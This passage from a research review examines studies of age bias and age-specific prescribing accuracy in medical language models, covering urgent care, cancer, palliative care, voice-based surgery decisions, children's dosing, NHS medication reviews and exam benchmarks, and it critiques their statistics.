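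A researcher could test these explanations by giving a model the same smoking history with a stated age of 16, 17, 18 or 19. A sudden rise in drug suggestions at 18 would point to a policy or to knowledge of the guidance, while a gradual rise would point to a looser association with youth. To tell policy from medical knowledge, the researcher could also ask about an unrelated problem, such as migraine, for which some drugs are approved only for adults. A rule about substances should affect only the answers on smoking, while caution about unapproved drugs should affect the answers on both problems.

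## Treatment recommendations for older patients in written and spoken cases

In the smoking study, teenagers heard the least about prescription drugs, and the 68-year-olds heard about as much as other adults or more. Researchers who study older patients, however, worry that a model will suggest less treatment because the patient is old. Doctors sometimes do this too. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care*, a study of hospital records, found that patients aged 80 and over had lower odds of admission to intensive care, in an analysis that also included frailty.

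The most direct way to test a model for the same pattern is to make the patient older and change nothing else in the case. Researchers have done this for urgent care, cancer, pain at the end of life and surgery. Few of these tests involve a choice between drugs, but a model that recommends less treatment for older people could do so in any of these decisions.

### Urgent care for the same symptoms

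In one of the earlier experiments, *Mixed methods assessment of the influence of demographics on medical advice*, Andreadis, Newman and colleagues (2024) described 27 common complaints as a patient would, varying the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. They ran the resulting 540 prompts through GPT-4 three times in July and August 2023. GPT-4 recommended urgent care significantly more often to 75-year-olds than to 25-year-olds. Sex and ethnicity made no significant difference to that advice, and the accuracy of the diagnoses did not vary significantly with age.

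The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) lists this result as an age bias. It defines demographic bias as any systematic variation in a model's output with a characteristic such as age. That definition would include appropriate differences, such as giving toddlers less paracetamol than adults. Only two of the review's 24 studies looked for age disparities, including the one discussed here, and both found them.

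GPT-4 may well have been right, because the same symptom is more often dangerous in an older person. The Canadian CT Head Rule, which doctors use to decide who needs a brain scan after a minor head injury, treats an age of 65 or over as a high-risk sign by itself. But a blocked nose is rarely urgent at 25 or at 75. An average over 27 complaints can't separate these cases, so the result needs a breakdown by symptom, with a doctor's judgment of how urgent each one is at each age. Sending an older person to hospital needlessly also does some harm, because a long wait in an emergency department can bring on confusion or an infection.

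### Advanced cancer and the last weeks of life

The difference went the other way in a conference abstract by McDarby, Mroz and colleagues (2024), *Examining Age Bias in ChatGPT Responses to User Questions*. The team had an imaginary patient with advanced cancer ask ChatGPT whether to look for other treatments or focus on quality of life, following a method from *A vignette-based evaluation of ChatGPT’s ability* (Nastasi, Courtright and colleagues, 2023). The patient was 45, 65 or 85, and the team also varied race, Hispanic ethnicity and insurance. The 96 answers work out to four for each of the 24 kinds of patient, or 32 for each age.

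Three people coded which of nine topics each answer mentioned. ChatGPT brought up clinical trials more often for the 45-year-old than for the two older patients (p = 0.01). It also seemed to suggest second opinions more often to younger patients, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Age made no significant difference to mentions of hospice care, palliative care or talking to a doctor.

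The evidence for the finding on trials is weak. With nine topics, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, which this result does not meet. If age had no effect and the topics were independent, the chance of a result this strong on at least one topic would still be roughly one in ten. The study also tested a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date, so it is mainly of historical interest.

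If the difference was real, it would be hard to justify, at least for 65-year-olds. More than half of Americans who develop cancer are 65 or older at diagnosis. Eligibility for a trial depends mainly on cancer type, general fitness and organ function, and since 2022 the FDA has encouraged companies to enrol more older people in cancer trials. An 85-year-old is less likely to be fit enough, but she still needs to know about a trial to decide whether to join it.

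In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) wrote 84 pairs of questions about patients closer to death. The questions in each pair differ in the patient's age, ethnicity or diagnosis, or in several of these. Where age differs, one patient is 30 and the other is over 75. In one pair, a doctor asks whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain, who is 30 in one version and 90 in the other. GPT-4o answered the questions in July 2024, and three palliative care doctors graded each pair of answers.

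Graders recorded bias in 26% of their ratings across all pairs. The most common concern was that an answer could lead a doctor to withhold care. The rate did not differ significantly between age, ethnicity and diagnosis, but each had so few pairs that the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

The graders agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. A majority saw bias in 15% of the pairs, while at least one grader saw it in 57%. All three thought the advice should be the same in 67 of the 84 pairs. They mostly disagreed about whether GPT-4o's two answers differed in a way that mattered.

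Graders could disagree about the opioid pair. Both patients should be offered an opioid, but a careful doctor would start the 90-year-old on a smaller dose because old kidneys are slow to clear the active substances the body makes from morphine. One grader could read "start with a low dose" as good prescribing and another as a reason to hold back.

Akhras and colleagues also wrote 100 leading questions, many of which contain a stereotype. One asks whether to refer people over 85 with cancer pain to specialists, given that pain is a natural part of ageing. GPT-4o firmly recommended the referral, but it accepted that pain can be natural in old age. All three graders marked the answer as biased. The treatment advice was correct, so a test that recorded only the recommendation would have passed it. But a doctor who read the false premise might take the next old patient's pain less seriously.

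### A claim of less aggressive treatment in 8 of 30 answers

A study of newer models appears to give the clearest evidence of undertreatment. Esmaeilzadeh (2025), in *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five cases with six prompt styles. Six clinicians scored the 90 answers, one for each combination of model, prompt style and case. The paper reports age bias in 8 of 30 answers about patients over 65, and describes the advice as less aggressive than for otherwise identical younger patients (odds ratio 2.34, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 4.89).

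The five cases are a woman of 25 with a urinary infection, a man of 45 with chest pain, a woman of 58 with weight loss and night sweats, a man of 72 with diabetes and several other illnesses, and an 89-year-old with dementia whose family disagrees about a feeding tube. Neither of the two oldest patients is matched with a younger but otherwise identical patient, so comparing them with the other three mostly compares illnesses. The paper's finding on gender has the same flaw, since it describes delayed heart tests for women although the only patient with chest pain is a man.

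The number of answers is also wrong for this design. Two patients are over 65, and three models with six prompts each would produce 36 answers about them, not 30.

The odds ratio can't be right either. Eight biased answers out of 30 give odds of 8 to 22, or 0.36. For the ratio to be 2.34, the odds in the comparison group must be about 0.155, which means that about 13% of those answers showed the same fault. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an odds ratio is:

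SE(ln OR) = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a and b are the counts of biased and unbiased answers in one group (8 and 22), and c and d are the same counts in the other. Even if the comparison group were infinitely large, so that its two terms vanished, the standard error would be √(1/8 + 1/22) = 0.41, and the interval would run from 1.04 to 5.26. The published interval is narrower. If the comparison group were the other 60 answers and eight of them were biased, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 7.1, a range that includes 1, the value for no difference.

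The clinicians had no criteria for "less aggressive". They noted possible bias while scoring each answer for usefulness, and Esmaeilzadeh acknowledges that this method was unstandardised and could have overestimated or underestimated bias. Each condition was also run only once, which further weakens the evidence. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested a model on 919 medical exam cases and found that harmless rewording changed its answers about as often as swapping the patient's gender did.

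Less aggressive treatment may even have been correct. The paper reports the age bias in the case of the 72-year-old, who has kidney disease, heart failure and episodes of low blood sugar. The American Diabetes Association recommends looser blood sugar targets for older people with several serious illnesses, because lowering blood sugar too aggressively can make them faint or fall. As for the 89-year-old, the American Geriatrics Society advises against feeding tubes in advanced dementia and recommends careful hand feeding. The figure of 8 in 30 should therefore not count as evidence that these models undertreat older patients.

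### Surgery and the sound of an older voice

A patient's voice reveals their approximate age even when they don't state it. *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) tested whether the sound of a patient's voice alone changes a model's advice on surgery.

They started from recordings of six people in their twenties and six aged 60 or over, half of them men, from a public collection of volunteers' speech. Three listeners had to agree that each speaker sounded like their age group. This check was necessary because, in a sample of 200 recordings, listeners misjudged the speaker's age group in 18%. A program then cloned each voice and read out 170 patient descriptions from DDXPlus, a set of computer-generated medical cases. (The full set has 36 voices, but the other 24 test emotion and all come from young speakers.)

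Six models that accept speech then decided whether each patient needed surgery. They could answer yes, maybe or no, and Tam and Chen counted only a yes. In one condition the models answered directly. In the other they reasoned step by step, which meant naming the likely disease before deciding. These are the shares of cases in which each model recommended surgery, with the gap in points between old and young voices:

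| Model | Direct: young | Direct: old | Gap | Step by step: young | Step by step: old | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0 | 8.4% | 5.4% | −3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 0.6% | −0.1 | 6.0% | 3.7% | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3% | 17.9% | −7.4 | 16.1% | 8.5% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 85.3% | 73.5% | −11.8 | 23.7% | 28.2% | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 16.8% | 14.9% | −1.9 | 25.8% | 22.6% | −3.2 |
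| DeSTA2.5 | 87.6% | 90.1% | +2.5 | 22.6% | 20.9% | −1.7 |

Tam and Chen report that four of the six models showed a significant age difference when answering directly. The gap was largest in the smaller of the two Alibaba models, which recommended surgery 11.8 points less often for older voices. Tam and Chen warn that a gap this large could leave elderly patients undertreated.

That model is a poor example of undertreatment. It recommended surgery for 97.6% of the same cases when it read them as text. Most of the 49 conditions in DDXPlus, such as pneumonia, anaemia and panic attacks, do not call for an operation. If the 170 cases have a similar mix, the model recommended far too much surgery for both age groups, and its advice was slightly better for older voices. The study compares how often the models recommended surgery for each group and does not measure how often they were right.

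Gemini 2.5 Flash provides better evidence. Its overall rates are more believable, and it recommended surgery 29% less often (in relative terms) for the older voices than for the younger ones.

Still, the models may have been reacting to something other than age. Speech recognition software got 8.9% of the words wrong in the old voices and 6.1% in the young ones, and the recordings in old voices were longer, averaging 42 seconds against 34. Small transcription errors can greatly change recommendations. The smaller Alibaba model's surgery rate fell from 97.6% to 14.8% when it read automatic transcripts of the recordings instead of the original text. GPT-4o-mini's results also raise doubt. It never correctly named a speaker's age group in a separate check, yet it had a 3-point gap between old and young voices when it reasoned. It may have detected age but declined to name it, or it may have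 misheard the older voices more often.

In a fairly simple follow-up, researchers could give a text model the transcripts of the old and young recordings separately. If the gap remained, transcription errors would explain it, since the text carries no sound. Comparing the old speakers with each other would also help, because there were only six and one badly cloned voice could shift the whole group's rate.

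### Step-by-step reasoning as a remedy

The number of models with a significant age difference rose from four to five when the models reasoned before answering. Tam and Chen had expected reasoning to narrow the age gaps, because a model that has settled on a diagnosis should base its decision on the disease. Reasoning did make the models more alike. DeSTA2.5, for example, recommended surgery in 89% of spoken cases when answering directly and in 28% after reasoning.

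Reasoning hardly changed the average size of the gap, which was 3.7 percentage points with reasoning and, based on the rates in the table, 4.0 without it. The paper gives 4.9 for direct answers, but that does not match its own rates. Reasoning shrank and reversed the largest gap, but it created gaps in two models that had almost none. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the relative difference grew with reasoning, from 29% fewer surgery recommendations for older voices to 47% fewer.

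Reasoning worked much better for gender than for age. Half of the models had a significant gap between male and female voices when they answered directly, and none did after reasoning. This may be because developers have worked harder on gender. In *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*, Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots about both subjects and found that they were often less visibly cautious about old age than about gender.

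Another possible explanation is that age often affects whether an operation is too risky, while sex seldom does, so a model reasoning about surgical risk may take age into account. Tam and Chen similarly suggest that reasoning may activate rules of thumb about age and surgery, in which case more reasoning could strengthen the effect. Such a rule is reasonable when nothing else is known about the patient, but sounding over 60 is a very weak reason to withhold an operation, since surgeons routinely repair hernias in people of 65.

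A model also needs instructions on how to handle age when it reasons. The factual-floor prompt that Yousefi and colleagues tested listed the drugs that every answer must contain, and it cut the age gaps sharply. Tam and Chen's prompt only instructed the model to give a diagnosis and then a decision. For surgery, a more promising prompt might instruct the model to list the facts in the case that raise the risk of an operation and to ignore how the patient sounds, but neither study tested this.

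Esmaeilzadeh tested prompts that go further, including one that asks a model which biases might affect its judgment. Clinicians gave the answers to these prompts higher scores overall. The paper reports that bias remained in 11.7% of answers to a prompt that puts safety first, but each style of prompt had only 15 answers, and 11.7% of 15 is not a whole number. The study therefore doesn't establish whether a warning about bias reduces unjustified age differences.

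### Undertreatment or appropriate caution

The direction of the age effect differed across these experiments. GPT-4 recommended urgent care for older people more often, ChatGPT mentioned clinical trials to them less often, and most of the speech models recommended less surgery for them, with exceptions.

A general belief that old patients are fragile could produce all three results. Someone who holds it would want an old person with a new symptom to see a doctor quickly, and would hesitate to put that person through an operation or an experimental treatment. Many doctors would do the same if they knew only the patient's age. The urgent-care advice is the easiest to justify, because a visit usually does little harm compared with missing a serious illness. Failing to mention trials is the hardest to justify, because mentioning one carries almost no risk.

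A researcher could separate caution from prejudice by varying fitness as well as age. If a model recommends a hernia repair to a fit man of 50 but not to an equally fit man of 80, the difference is probably unjustified. If it advises against surgery for a frail man at both ages, it is responding appropriately to his frailty.

Some other recent studies of older patients do not compare cases that differ only in age. In *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 0.78 for the oldest group and 0.67 for the youngest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the older patients had common heart and joint diseases and the younger ones had rarer hormonal disorders, so the gap probably reflects the diseases. *ChatGPT’s Attitude, Knowledge, and Clinical Application in Geriatrics Practice and Education* found that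 ChatGPT gave less age-biased answers than medical trainees on a questionnaire about attitudes to older people, but a model that expresses the right attitude can still choose the wrong treatment.

Models can also recommend drugs with too little caution. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease who had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other kinds of heart drug nine months earlier. The AI system recommended restarting all of them, which the evaluators thought might suit a younger patient but not her. If the system would have given a 50-year-old the same advice, it failed to adjust for her age.

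## Whether models get age-specific prescribing right

To catch a missed age adjustment, a researcher has to work out in advance what each patient should be prescribed. Knowing the correct answer also lets the researcher tell which of two different answers is wrong. Children's doses suit this kind of test well because the correct answer is usually a number or a narrow range.

### Calculating a child's dose

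The easiest tests give the dose per kilogram and require only arithmetic. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025), Levin, Orkaby and colleagues gave nine such questions to 101 nurses who work with children and to three language models. In one, a 10-kilogram child needs 10 milligrams per kilogram of the painkiller dipyrone, from a bottle with 1.25 grams in every 5 millilitres. The child needs 100 milligrams and each millilitre contains 250 milligrams, so the answer is 0.4 millilitres.

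The nurses averaged 93%. GPT-4o and Claude answered all nine questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got three wrong, and each time its dose was too low. The test was in mid-2024, and newer models are probably better at arithmetic. But nine questions can't show that a model is safe, since a model that gets an average of one in ten calculations wrong would still have a 39% chance of a perfect score.

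A prescriber also has to know how many milligrams per kilogram to give. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way for hospitals to review failures of clinical AI, includes an example about a four-year-old boy with an ear infection. The doctor's prompt gives his weight as 17 kilograms. Claude Opus 4.7 recommends the antibiotic amoxicillin "at standard dosing" and gives no number. The expected answer is 80 to 90 milligrams per kilogram a day:

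17 kg × 80 mg/kg = 1,360 mg a day

17 kg × 90 mg/kg = 1,530 mg a day

Many adults take about the same amount (500 milligrams three times a day), so a reader who assumed that a small child needs a small dose would give too little. But British guidance for the same infection gives a four-year-old 250 milligrams three times a day, or 750 in all. "Standard dosing" could therefore mean either of two daily amounts, one twice the other, and anyone writing an answer key for children's doses has to choose which country's guidance to follow. The example may be only an illustration, and a single answer gives no error rate in any case.

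Hospital patients can be much harder to dose. In *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six free chatbots about antibiotics for three invented patients with kidney failure: a woman of 25, a boy of 11 and a girl of 2. The two children were on a machine that continuously filters the blood, which removes some of the drug along with the waste. Six investigators put each case to each chatbot between July and September 2025 and compared the answers with doses they had agreed on beforehand from published research.

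On average, 63% of the recommendations matched the research, with partial credit for the right total daily dose on a different schedule. OpenEvidence, a chatbot built for clinicians, scored 94%, ChatGPT 50% and Gemini 28%. These figures combine the adult with the two children, so they don't show whether the chatbots did worse for children. Evidence on dosing is also limited for such patients, and experts often give a range.

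One of Claude's answers about the two-year-old contained two errors. She weighed 10 kilograms and needed the antibiotic meropenem, for which the investigators' review of the research supported 80 to 120 milligrams per kilogram a day as a continuous drip. That is 800 to 1,200 milligrams a day. Claude correctly worked out how fast the machine would filter her blood, then recommended only 320 to 400 milligrams a day, at most half of what she needed. It also converted this dose into an hourly rate and made a tenfold mistake:

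320 mg ÷ 10 kg ÷ 24 h = 1.3 mg/kg/h

400 mg ÷ 10 kg ÷ 24 h = 1.7 mg/kg/h

Claude gave the rate as 13 to 17. A nurse who followed the daily total would undertreat a serious infection, while one who set the pump to the hourly rate would give 3,120 to 4,080 milligrams of meropenem a day. That is at least 2.6 times the highest dose the research supports, and too much meropenem can cause seizures.

A tenfold error is the most dangerous kind in these dosing tests. Giving an adult ten times the correct dose would often mean opening a suspicious number of vials or packets, but ten times a small child's dose may still fit in one syringe. Hambrick and colleagues add that the correct equations around the mistake make it more convincing.

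The chatbots also gave inconsistent doses. When one investigator asked the same question three times, the daily dose varied by an average of 469% for ChatGPT and 50% for OpenEvidence, measured against the lowest of the three answers. With this much variation, a researcher who asked once about a toddler and once about an adult could easily mistake chance for an effect of age.

### Checking a child's prescription

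A hospital could instead let doctors choose the dose and have a model look for mistakes. For *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025), Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues wrote 60 cases about children and planted one error in half of them: a wrong dose in 12, a wrong frequency in eight and a wrong drug in ten. In August 2025 they asked four chatbots whether each case contained an error. These are the results in English:

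| Chatbot | Errors missed, of 30 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 or 3 | 11 |

(The paper's figures for Gemini disagree with each other. A chatbot that named the wrong error counts as having missed the real one.)

False alarms could make such a tool useless. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain an error. At GPT-5's rates, the tool would catch 45 of them but also raise about 253 false alarms among the other 950, so only 15% of its warnings would be right. Pharmacists who get that many false alarms tend to stop reading the warnings.

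Copilot did best, although Microsoft had moved it to GPT-5 that same month. It beat GPT-5 itself by three cases out of 60, which may be due to chance or to how Microsoft set up Copilot. GPT-5 did worse in Arabic, missing five errors instead of three, and found only two of the six errors in cases about breathing problems.

The cases were tidier than real prescriptions, with complete information and at most one mistake. The results combine the three types of error, so they don't show how often a chatbot overlooked a wrong dose. Each case also had one fixed age, so the test can't show whether a chatbot that spots a mistake in a 2-year-old's prescription would spot the same one in a 12-year-old's.

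Parents are more likely to ask whether they can give another dose of ibuprofen, but the closest test of that question covers only adults. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit, and had eight models answer yes, no or "ambiguous". Accuracy ranged from 45% to 62%. The newest model, GPT-5.6-terra, approved 15% of the doses it should have refused, and GPT-4o-mini approved 48%.

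Some of these mistakes are less alarming than they sound, because the answer key is based on the labels of particular US products, which can set a daily limit below the general maximum. When Kousar and colleagues gave the models the label information, accuracy improved, but the models could then overlook missing facts, such as the time of the person's last dose.

Missing facts would matter even more for a child, whose dose also depends on weight and on the strength of the medicine the parent has. US ibuprofen drops for infants contain 40 milligrams per millilitre, and the liquid for older children contains 20. A parent who gives 5 millilitres of the infant drops instead of the children's liquid doubles the dose. A model should ask for the child's weight and the strength on the label before it answers, and a test of prescribing for children could score whether it does.

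### Reviewing older patients' medicines

For older adults, the comparable task is to find potentially inappropriate medicines, the drugs that lists such as the Beers Criteria advise against. The first step is to check the patient's medicines against the list, which ordinary software can do. The second is to decide whether an entry's conditions and exceptions apply to this patient and, if so, what to do. For ibuprofen, for example, that decision depends partly on how long the patient will take it.

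*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, the study that included the frail 80-year-old woman, tested both steps on real records, though for adults of all ages and every kind of medication problem. The researchers selected 300 patients from the coded records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, then excluded 23, mostly because of poor data. A third of the 300 had set off at least one of ten established warnings for risky prescribing, and another third were similar patients who had not, so problems were far more common in the sample than in the population.

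The system was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It read each patient's record, listed any problems and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then marked its work at three levels:

| Level | What the clinician checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the system flag patients who had a problem? | 206 of 206 |
| 1 | Did it leave the other patients alone? | 59 of 71 |
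| 2 | Where there was a problem, did it identify every issue correctly? | 121 of 206 |
| 3 | Where it had done so, did it propose the right action? | 71 of 121 |

The system looks excellent at the first level, but it was completely right about only 130 of the 277 patients (47%), and 59 of those 130 needed no action. It got everything right for 71 (34%) of the 206 patients who had a problem. The system fell short at the second level for 85 patients. It raised both real and mistaken issues for 57 of them and overlooked an issue for the other 28.

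Even the first-level result, 96% agreement on whether a patient had a problem, is probably too high, because the clinician could see the system's answer while judging each record. When the researchers reran the system, it again flagged 96% of the patients it had flagged before, but only 63% of those it hadn't flagged stayed unflagged. From these rates, they calculated that the system should agree with the clinician about 88% of the time.

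The researchers found 178 separate failures and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate, a drug that specialists start, without asking the specialist |
| Following a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart drug in the frail woman of 80 |
| Misunderstanding how the NHS prescribes | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, when the patient took both to make up one dose |
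| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Describing an angina drug as an opioid |
| Choosing an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | Stopping a drug at once when the dose should come down gradually |

Only 14% of the failures came from wrong facts, so a system like this would gain little from a better drug reference alone, and more from asking questions. The overconfidence may come partly from the instructions, which required specific actions and ruled out vague ones such as advising a review. But the system still proposed the four heart drugs even though the instructions also required it to consider whether a patient was near the end of life and not to infer a need for treatment from a frailty code.

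For frail patients, the system proposed unsuitable treatment and also missed chances to stop drugs when the patient did not have long to live. It often overlooked a high anticholinergic burden, the combined effect of drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine. In older people, this can cause confusion, constipation and falls.

In one case the system did notice the burden. A 76-year-old woman with memory problems and constipation was taking 10 milligrams a night of amitriptyline, an old antidepressant that the Beers panel advises older adults to avoid. The system recommended stopping it immediately, but the clinician wanted to reduce the dose gradually to prevent withdrawal symptoms. This answer would have received full marks on a test that checked only whether a model could find the listed drug.

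A clinician judged that 48% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice unchecked, 44% would cause mild harm, and 7.5% would cause moderate harm. The only failure that could have caused severe harm was advice to immediately stop verapamil in a patient who needed it to control a fast heart rate.

### Age and ethnicity in the NHS records

The system did worse for older patients. The correlation between age and the clinician's score was −0.25, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse link. But older patients also had more illnesses and took more drugs, and the score fell as either increased. After the researchers adjusted for both, the correlation with age shrank to −0.08, which could easily be chance.

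The researchers conclude that all three measures reflect one thing, the complexity of the patient. That is plausible, but the measures overlap so much that 277 patients are too few to rule out a small separate effect of age. Either way, the review is more likely to be wrong for an older patient. If the researchers are right, a developer would need to improve how the system handles complicated records, and telling it to ignore age would achieve little.

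The researchers varied patients' ethnicity but not their age. They added one line to each record, describing the patient as White, Asian or Black, and ran every version three times. A second language model scored the answers against a key based on the clinician's judgments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.472 for White patients, 0.474 for Asian patients and 0.471 for Black patients (p = 0.98).

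This is good evidence against a large ethnic gap in accuracy for this system. It is weaker evidence that the advice stayed the same, because a system can recommend different drugs to two patients and score the same for both. One added line may also have little influence in a record with hundreds of entries, and a name or a doctor's description might affect a model more.

The same method would not work for age. A line that gave the 80-year-old's age as 45 would contradict decades of dated entries in her record. It would also change the correct answer, since restarting the heart drugs might be right at 45. The clinician would then have to mark every record again for each new age.

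### Exam questions with a fixed answer key

In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, Ahmed and Sadka did change the patient's age, and they kept the original answer key. They took 1,272 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, the exam collection that also supplied the cases for the painkiller study. For each of the 1,129 questions that stated the patient's age in the usual form, a program wrote three new versions, changing the sex in one, the ethnicity in another and the age in the third. The originals and the new versions make up a set of 4,659 items called MedQA-Demog.

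The program added 20 years to the ages of patients under 18, 25 years to those aged 18 to 39, and 15 years to those aged 40 to 64, and it subtracted 15 years from the ages of patients 65 or over.

The researchers tested one small open model, Mistral 7B:

| Version | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 543 of 1,272 | 42.7% |
| Different sex | 454 of 1,129 | 40.2% |
| Different ethnicity | 458 of 1,129 | 40.6% |
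| Different age | 437 of 1,129 | 38.7% |

The four-point fall for age was just significant on its own (p = 0.048) but not after correcting for three comparisons. The original set also includes 143 questions with no altered version, so the comparison is not quite like for like. The three altered sets do match each other, and the age versions produced only 17 to 21 fewer correct answers than the other two. Ahmed and Sadka conclude that the model shows no systematic demographic bias.

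A second analysis in the same paper, which divides the questions by whether the model answered the original correctly, makes that conclusion harder to trust. The model was right on only 330 of the 1,272 originals, or 26%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. When it got the original wrong, it got every altered version wrong too, and when it got the original right, it got nearly every altered version right. A model that chose the same letter every time would produce much the same pattern. A model this weak can look fair simply because its answers depend little on the patient.

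The fixed answer key is a problem for any model, however good. One example is apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The usual dose is 5 milligrams twice a day, but the US label halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having raised blood creatinine.

Suppose an exam question asks for the dose for a man of 82 who weighs 58 kilograms and has normal creatinine. He meets two conditions, so the answer is 2.5 milligrams. The MedQA-Demog rule would change his age to 67. He would then meet only one condition and need 5 milligrams, but the answer key would still give 2.5. A model that followed the drug's label at both ages would be marked wrong at 67, while one that ignored his age and gave 2.5 both times would get full marks, even though that dose would give the 67-year-old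 too little protection against a stroke.

Under the age-conditional standard, the design assumes that guidance is always the same at both ages. It can detect some unjustified differences, but it counts a missed age adjustment as a success and a justified difference as an error. The assumption also fails for many diagnoses. A lump in the abdomen of a five-year-old may be Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer that would be very unlikely at 25.

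The researchers report that more than 95% of the altered questions kept their meaning and correct answer in a manual check. But if 5% of the age versions had the wrong answer key, that would be 56 questions, well over the gap of 17 to 21 questions between the age versions and the others. The set would be much more useful if clinicians sorted the age versions into those with the same answer, those with a new answer and those that no longer make sense. Researchers could then score the first two groups separately.

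### Accuracy by age group when the illnesses differ

Other tests compare accuracy between age groups without changing anyone's age. *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* tested seven models on questions from 25 invented people who wanted to live longer, with reference answers approved by physicians. The questions were about fasting, eating less, exercise, supplements or rapamycin, a transplant drug that some healthy people take to try to slow ageing. All seven models did best for people over 60, but accuracy did not rise steadily with age. GPT-4o's lowest score, 0.63, was for people aged 40 to 60.

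The researchers suggest that the mix of common and rare illnesses explains at least part of this. Four of the seven oldest people had osteoporosis, muscle loss or heart disease that made the plan they asked about unsafe. Five of the 18 younger people showed signs of a hormonal disorder, such as Cushing's syndrome, that needed attention first.

This explanation is convincing, and the evidence for an age effect is already weak. The researchers reworded the 25 cases into 1,000 prompts and collected 56,000 answers, so even small gaps are statistically significant. But rewording doesn't add patients, and the oldest group has only seven, so one or two easy cases could raise every model's score for that group. To separate age from illness, researchers would have to test cases in which a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old have the same disease, which the team leaves to future work.

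Students at Texas Christian University have begun a larger test, using 10,679 health scenarios in versions for teenagers, young adults, middle-aged people and seniors. They report preliminary results in which GPT-5 mini and a very small Llama model gave less safe advice when the prompt stated an age. The test scored the general safety of the advice, so it does not show whether a drug or dose was right for the patient's age.

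### Age details lost in research summaries

A model can also go wrong before anyone mentions a patient, by losing track of which age groups the research covered. In *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025), Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues tested this with 44 published reviews of medical research, 14 on adults, 15 on children and 15 on older adults. For each review, they asked three models to summarize the abstracts of the studies behind it, about 1,200 abstracts in all. They compared the age details in each summary, such as "older adults" or a mean age, with those in the published review's abstract.

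These are the shares of age details that each model kept:

| Model | Adults | Children | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 81% | 84% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78% | 97% | 98% |
| Longformer | 45% | 91% | 95% |

The paper's title is too broad, because all three models kept more than 90% of the details about older adults. They lost the most detail in research on adults aged 18 to 59. This could be because writers often treat that group as the default and may not mention age prominently, but Aghaebe and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

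They also measured the share of age details in each summary that were invented, which was 12% to 14% for GPT-4.1 Nano. One summary of research on helping young adults stop smoking mentioned prisoners, who do not appear in the published abstract. Such details may not all be false, because the team compared the summaries with the review and not with the original studies, one of which could have included prisoners. Qwen's scores for invention are hard to interpret because some exceed 1, which is impossible for a share.

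Telling the models which age group the studies covered did not reliably help. With that information, GPT-4.1 Nano kept slightly more details about children (87%) but fewer about older adults (85%) and far fewer about adults (62%). It may have left out details that the prompt already stated. All three models are small or old, so the rates probably don't apply to the best current systems.

The study did not cover drug advice, but a detail lost from a summary could affect it. Many medical chatbots search for relevant research and base their answers on what they find. Suppose every trial of a new sleeping pill enrolled people aged 18 to 59, and a model summarises the trials without the age range. A chatbot answering a question about an 80-year-old could then find the summary, read that the drug helped "patients", and recommend the pill. Checking the answer against the summary would not reveal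 the mistake, because the two agree.

An invented detail could do as much damage. If the summary falsely said that the trials included older adults, the chatbot would seem to have direct evidence for the 80-year-old. A developer could guard against both errors by copying each trial's age limits from the trial's own record, storing them separately from the summary, and having the chatbot compare them with the patient's age before it recommends a drug.

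## Age effects compared with ethnicity effects

Researchers have tested language models for ethnic bias much more often than for age bias. The painkiller study by Maslenkova and colleagues is one of the few that measured both in the same way. They added ethnic labels to exam cases about pain, as they did with ages, and counted how many of nine opioids became significantly more or less likely than in a neutral prompt.

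### Ethnicity scores in the painkiller models

The team used seven ethnic labels from the US Census Bureau. These are the opioid results for the Llama model trained on the medical collection HC4, with its age results below them:

| Label | More likely | Less likely | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| Asian | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Black or African American | 7 | 0 | +7 |
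| Hispanic or Latino | 7 | 0 | +7 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| White | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Child | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Young adult | 5 | 2 | +3 |
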